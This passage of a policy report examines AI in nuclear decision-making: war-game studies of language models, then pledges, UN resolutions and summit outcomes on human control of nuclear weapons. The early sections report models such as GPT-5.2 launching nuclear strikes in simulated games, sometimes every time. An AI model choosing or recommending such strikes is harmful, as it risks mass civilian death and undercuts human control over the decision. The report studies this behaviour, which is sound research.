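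Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) instead asked eight models single multiple-choice questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. In 76 escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though they chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. The answers were also inconsistent, with all five matching in only 43% of cases when the researchers asked the same question five times.

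*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine language models with a board game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When playing in English, GPT-5.2 launched the strike every time, even when it was already winning.

GPT-5.2 was in all three of these studies, and its willingness to use nuclear weapons ranged from almost none to total. The percentages measure different things, but the gap is too wide to support any general statement about how aggressive the model is. None of the studies had human players, so it remains unclear whether language models are more likely than people to choose nuclear war. The unstable answers may be the more useful finding for decision support, because it is hard to rely on an adviser whose recommendation changes when someone repeats the question.

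### Can AI judge intentions and moral costs?

Chernavskikh and Palayer write that AI, "at least for now", cannot exercise doubt, recognise the taboo on nuclear weapons or intuitively weigh moral and strategic consequences. This looks too broad in light of newer studies. In Payne's games without deadlines, Claude's forecasts of its opponent's next move were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000. The models also wrote about their own possible biases.

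But forecasts could fail at critical moments. In one game with a deadline, Gemini flagged that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide a real attack but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, and lost to a nuclear strike. Also, the opponents were other models, so the games don't show how well AI can predict a human leader.

Touchent's experiment bears on moral judgement because some models mentioned civilians or ethics although the instructions did not. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. It launched in 1 of the 13 English runs where its reasoning contained moral language, and in 11 of the other 17. A further test suggested that the language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. Given the English instructions, it launched in 37% of runs when told to reason in Japanese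 and 93% when told to reason in English. A model can therefore bring up moral costs that its instructions don't mention, but whether it does so may depend on the language it reasons in, so Chernavskikh and Palayer's warning still holds if it is about reliability.

### Could better information calm a crisis?

AI might also prevent a nuclear war by exposing a false alarm or showing that an opponent is not preparing to attack. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. A system that compared satellite and radar data quickly could leave a leader more time to think.

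Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information and amplify the blind spots in their thinking. Surveillance images can reassure a state that an opponent's launchers are still at their base, but the same images also show where to strike the launchers.

The 2020 report discusses the possible benefits of AI at greater length than no. 2025/06. Boulanin and colleagues argue that AI could make relations more stable if a weaker state used it to improve its nuclear forces, because both sides would then remain vulnerable to retaliation. The effect could be the opposite if the stronger state gained the advantage. They also found it hard to imagine AI alone causing nuclear use, since political tensions and poor communication would matter at least as much. In SIPRI's press release for the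 report, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, co-author Topychkanov warned against both overestimating the danger from AI and underestimating the risk of doing nothing.

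## What rules could govern AI in nuclear forces?

No international agreement deals specifically with AI in nuclear forces. In no. 2025/03, Su and colleagues search the few official statements that mention nuclear weapons, and broader initiatives on military AI, for rules that could fill the gap. They find that governments have so far promised little more than to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person must take part before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. They want states to specify how much human control they mean, and to set red lines for the type and extent of AI in nuclear systems.

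### The promise of human control

The usual wording on human control of nuclear weapons comes from a working paper that France, the UK and the US submitted in July 2022 to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty recognises these three states, China and Russia as nuclear weapon states, which commit to pursuing disarmament. Its other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In the working paper, the three governments promised to keep "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers the information that reaches a leader, the decision itself and the steps that carry out an order. The governments also promised procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do.

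In February 2023 the US put the same words into a draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement for other states to endorse. It removed them before the launch that November because consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, an October 2025 SIPRI report by Su, Wan and colleagues, explains the removal more fully. Officials from states without nuclear weapons worried that a promise of human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

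The sentence appeared again in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action from the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). These summits bring together governments, companies and researchers. More than 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, including four with nuclear weapons: France, Pakistan, the UK and the US. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint.

Two months later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This committed China to the principle, but the wording was narrower and left out the actions that inform and execute the decision. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position by October 2025. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which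 leaves open the possibility of doing so later.

### What general rules on military AI could add

Su and colleagues compare five initiatives on military AI: a position paper that China submitted to the UN talks on conventional weapons in 2021, the Call to Action from the first REAIM summit in 2023, the US-led declaration, the 2024 blueprint and a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024. None is legally binding. They sort the initiatives' measures under four headings: awareness, responsibility, safety and security.

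All five initiatives call for dialogue about the risks. Dialogue matters for nuclear forces partly because their supply chains are long, and a subcontractor may adopt AI before the government has considered it. Secrecy limits what outsiders can contribute, although companies and researchers can still explain the general weaknesses of AI. The existing red lines are less useful. China's paper rejects using AI to start a war or "pursue hegemony", and all five initiatives call for compliance with international law. But the ICRC considers it "extremely doubtful" that anyone could use nuclear weapons in accordance with international humanitarian law, so a promise to obey that law doesn't help a government decide which software to allow in its nuclear forces.

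Responsibility measures keep humans accountable and train them to understand the systems they use. China proposes that each state set up an accountability mechanism. The US-led declaration asks senior officials to oversee applications with serious consequences, and calls for training both the people who approve AI systems and those who operate them. A state could do all this inside its nuclear forces without revealing anything. Agreeing on a common standard would be harder, because nuclear-armed states authorise launches in different ways and publish different amounts about their chains of command.

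**Safety.** The declaration and the blueprint call for continuous monitoring of AI systems, and four of the five initiatives include measures on data. Civilian nuclear power offers a model, since the International Atomic Energy Agency sets safety standards and countries review one another's practices. But the NPT's non-proliferation duties restrict what states can share about nuclear weapons, so checks on training data would have to stay within one country, or at most between allies such as the UK and the US, which have had a nuclear cooperation agreement since 1958. Su and colleagues see a partial solution in the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, in which states with and without nuclear weapons work together despite limits on what they can tell each other.

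**Security.** The aim is to protect AI systems from attack and keep them away from terrorists and other dangerous users. The blueprint is the most explicit of the five about hostile attacks. Nuclear diplomacy already has rules against proliferation, including a 2004 Security Council resolution that requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Export controls work less well for AI, because software is easy to copy and has many civilian uses. In 2024, for example, the Chinese military adapted a publicly available language model from the American company Meta for intelligence analysis.

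### Which systems would the wording forbid?

Three hypothetical systems show how much the pledges leave unresolved. The first is an early-warning classifier that searches satellite and radar data for missile launches. The second ranks possible responses to an attack. The third launches missiles automatically when it detects an attack.

| System | 2022 and 2024 wording: actions that inform and execute the decision | Biden and Xi's wording: the decision itself |
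|---|---|---|
| Early-warning classifier | Allowed with human involvement, but unclear how much | Probably not covered |
| Response-ranking program | Allowed with human involvement, but unclear how much | Allowed if the leader makes the final choice |
| Automatic launch | Forbidden | Forbidden, though a leader might claim to have decided in advance |

Suppose the classifier screens 10,000 heat signals a year and shows officers the 10 most suspicious. The officers check all 10, so humans are involved, but the software alone dismisses the other 9,990, and one of those could be a real launch. The pledge doesn't settle whether officers must check a sample of the dismissed signals, or whether a second type of sensor must confirm an alarm before it reaches the leader.

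The ranking program might rank 12 responses and show the leader the top three. If waiting for more information comes fourth, the leader may never see that option, even though a human still makes the choice. The 2022 promise to give leaders time to consider their options counts against such a design, but it sets no minimum time and doesn't specify which options they must see.

A leader could switch on an automatic launch system during a crisis, and it could fire hours later, after the leader had died or lost contact. A government might argue that the leader had made the decision by switching it on. The 2022 wording leaves less room for this argument because it also requires human involvement in executing the decision.

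The pledges are thus clearest about a kind of system that, as far as SIPRI knows, nobody operates. They are vague about warning and decision support, where several nuclear-armed states have explored using AI. This supports the call for red lines on the extent as well as the type of AI use. For the classifier, states could agree that an alarm from a single AI system is never enough to begin a launch decision. For the ranking program, they could require that the options always include waiting.

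A 2024 UN report on the autonomous weapons talks provides some of the missing detail. It lists what human operators need, including enough information about the system and the ability to limit its tasks and switch it off. For the classifier, this would mean officers could turn it off and still read the sensors themselves.

### Obstacles and possible ways round them

States define AI differently, and a rule based on technical features, such as the size of a model, may soon be out of date. Su and colleagues recommend two tiers of rules. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions, and would then add specific limits for particular systems. The first commitment avoids much of the argument over definitions, because a rule that only a human may order a launch works equally well for a neural network and for simple automation from the 1970s. Limits on warning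 systems would be harder to write this way, because those systems have long relied on some automation and the dispute is over how much to allow.

Verification is a more serious problem. Installing AI need not change how a missile or a command post looks from outside, and inspectors would need access that no nuclear-armed state is likely to give. Even with access, they might not be able to tell how much the software had influenced a decision. Su and colleagues accept that adequate verification is "practically impossible", and instead propose confidence-building measures, which make a state's behaviour easier to predict. Examples include hotlines, talks between armed forces about doctrine, and sharing the results of tests in which experts try to make an AI model fail.

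An unverified pledge can still have some effect, because officers and legislators can hold their own government to it. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to ban federal spending on autonomous nuclear launches. But this pressure depends on domestic politics, and a rival has little reason to rely on it.

Rivals may also refuse to disclose anything, especially if they hope that AI will give them an advantage. Russia was reportedly reluctant to discuss an American proposal for a joint commitment by the five recognised nuclear weapon states. Su and colleagues suggest that like-minded countries start by agreeing on test methods and risk assessments, perhaps through AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the UK and the US. That is feasible, but the most dangerous misunderstandings are likely to be between opponents, and China and Russia would learn little from standards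 shared among allies. Starting with threats that worry every government, such as terrorists tampering with AI systems, might persuade more countries to take part.

Informal meetings are another way to involve rivals. Su and colleagues want states to identify scenarios in which AI could lead to unintended escalation. SIPRI has held a two-day workshop in Stockholm based on three such scenarios, attended by diplomats and experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states.

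It is also unclear where official talks should take place. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea are outside the NPT, so the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises may fear that limits agreed there would put them at a disadvantage. The REAIM summits are more open, but such a large and varied group is badly suited to discussing nuclear secrets. In March 2025 Su and colleagues thought a separate forum for AI and nuclear weapons "could be a valuable step". By October they considered one unrealistic, because of poor relations between nuclear-armed states and large differences in their technology, and preferred existing forums.

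### More practical proposals

The October report gives more background than no. 2025/03 on how individual states view the risks, and its proposals are more concrete. One is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. To prevent evasion, the ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. A ban is easiest to agree on before anyone has such weapons in service, but Russia is working on the Poseidon underwater drone and so has a reason to object.

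Su and colleagues also suggest rules for behaviour, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea. Such rules could cover, for example, underwater drones that follow another country's missile submarines. This partly avoids the verification problem, because a navy can sometimes observe whether a drone keeps its distance but cannot inspect the software in a foreign command post.

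Their other confidence-building measures include national declarations on the use of AI in nuclear forces and hotlines for incidents that involve AI. They think a hotline could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan. During the conflict of May 2025, Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to an adviser to its prime minister. A phone call could not have settled that in time, so a hotline would be more useful earlier in a crisis, or afterwards, to explain a malfunction before the other side retaliated.

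Regulators in each country could set stricter standards for AI in nuclear systems than for other military software, much as the EU's AI Act does for riskier civilian uses. This is probably the easiest proposal to carry out because it needs no agreement with a rival, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

### The UN vote of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico had proposed. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands "human control and oversight" over all nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own.

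For the three invented systems, the resolution mainly strengthens the case against automatic launch. It also requires oversight of the classifier and the ranking program if they are part of the command system, but doesn't define oversight. It answers the worry that human control could legitimise nuclear weapons, because its demands apply only "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" and it affirms that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament.

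The UN General Assembly passed the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore. China, France and the UK therefore did not support a text that mentions their own pledges of human control. The most likely reason is that its requests, which include published policies, go beyond those pledges, but the vote alone doesn't prove this.

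The US voted against the resolution. It also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which it said could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi joining the US in voting against it. A year earlier, the US government had been the main promoter of voluntary rules on military AI.

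### The REAIM summit in Spain

The United States also did not support the outcome document of the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña on 4–5 February 2026. The document, "Pathways to Action", has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that states would share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security". Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed the document at the summit.

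More followed, and the official list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. France, Pakistan and the UK are the only nuclear-armed states on it. According to RSIS (2026), the declaration was the first REAIM outcome document that neither China nor the US supported, and it is unclear whether there will be another summit. Su and colleagues had recommended REAIM as a place to develop ideas on AI and nuclear weapons. It can still do that for the countries that take part, but it looks less promising as a route to agreement between the largest nuclear powers.

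### The NPT review conference of 2026

The NPT's parties met in New York in April and May 2026 for their five-yearly review. Early drafts of the outcome document called for human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that many states supported this and that several wanted the text to mention decisions on nuclear use explicitly. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea and Switzerland among the supporters. Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary.

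On 21 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet, circulated a new draft. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, found that it dropped the previous version's call for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" and mentioned only discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies.

The passage was removed, but the conference still ended the next day without agreement, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The main obstacle at the end was a dispute about Iran, not human control.

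Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to use human control as a bargaining chip in later negotiations. That may be true of Russia, the only state they name as objecting. It is less convincing for France and the UK, which have promised human control since 2022 and endorsed the REAIM document in February. The next NPT review conference is not until 2031, but the General Assembly's resolution put AI in nuclear command on the agenda for its session beginning in 2026.
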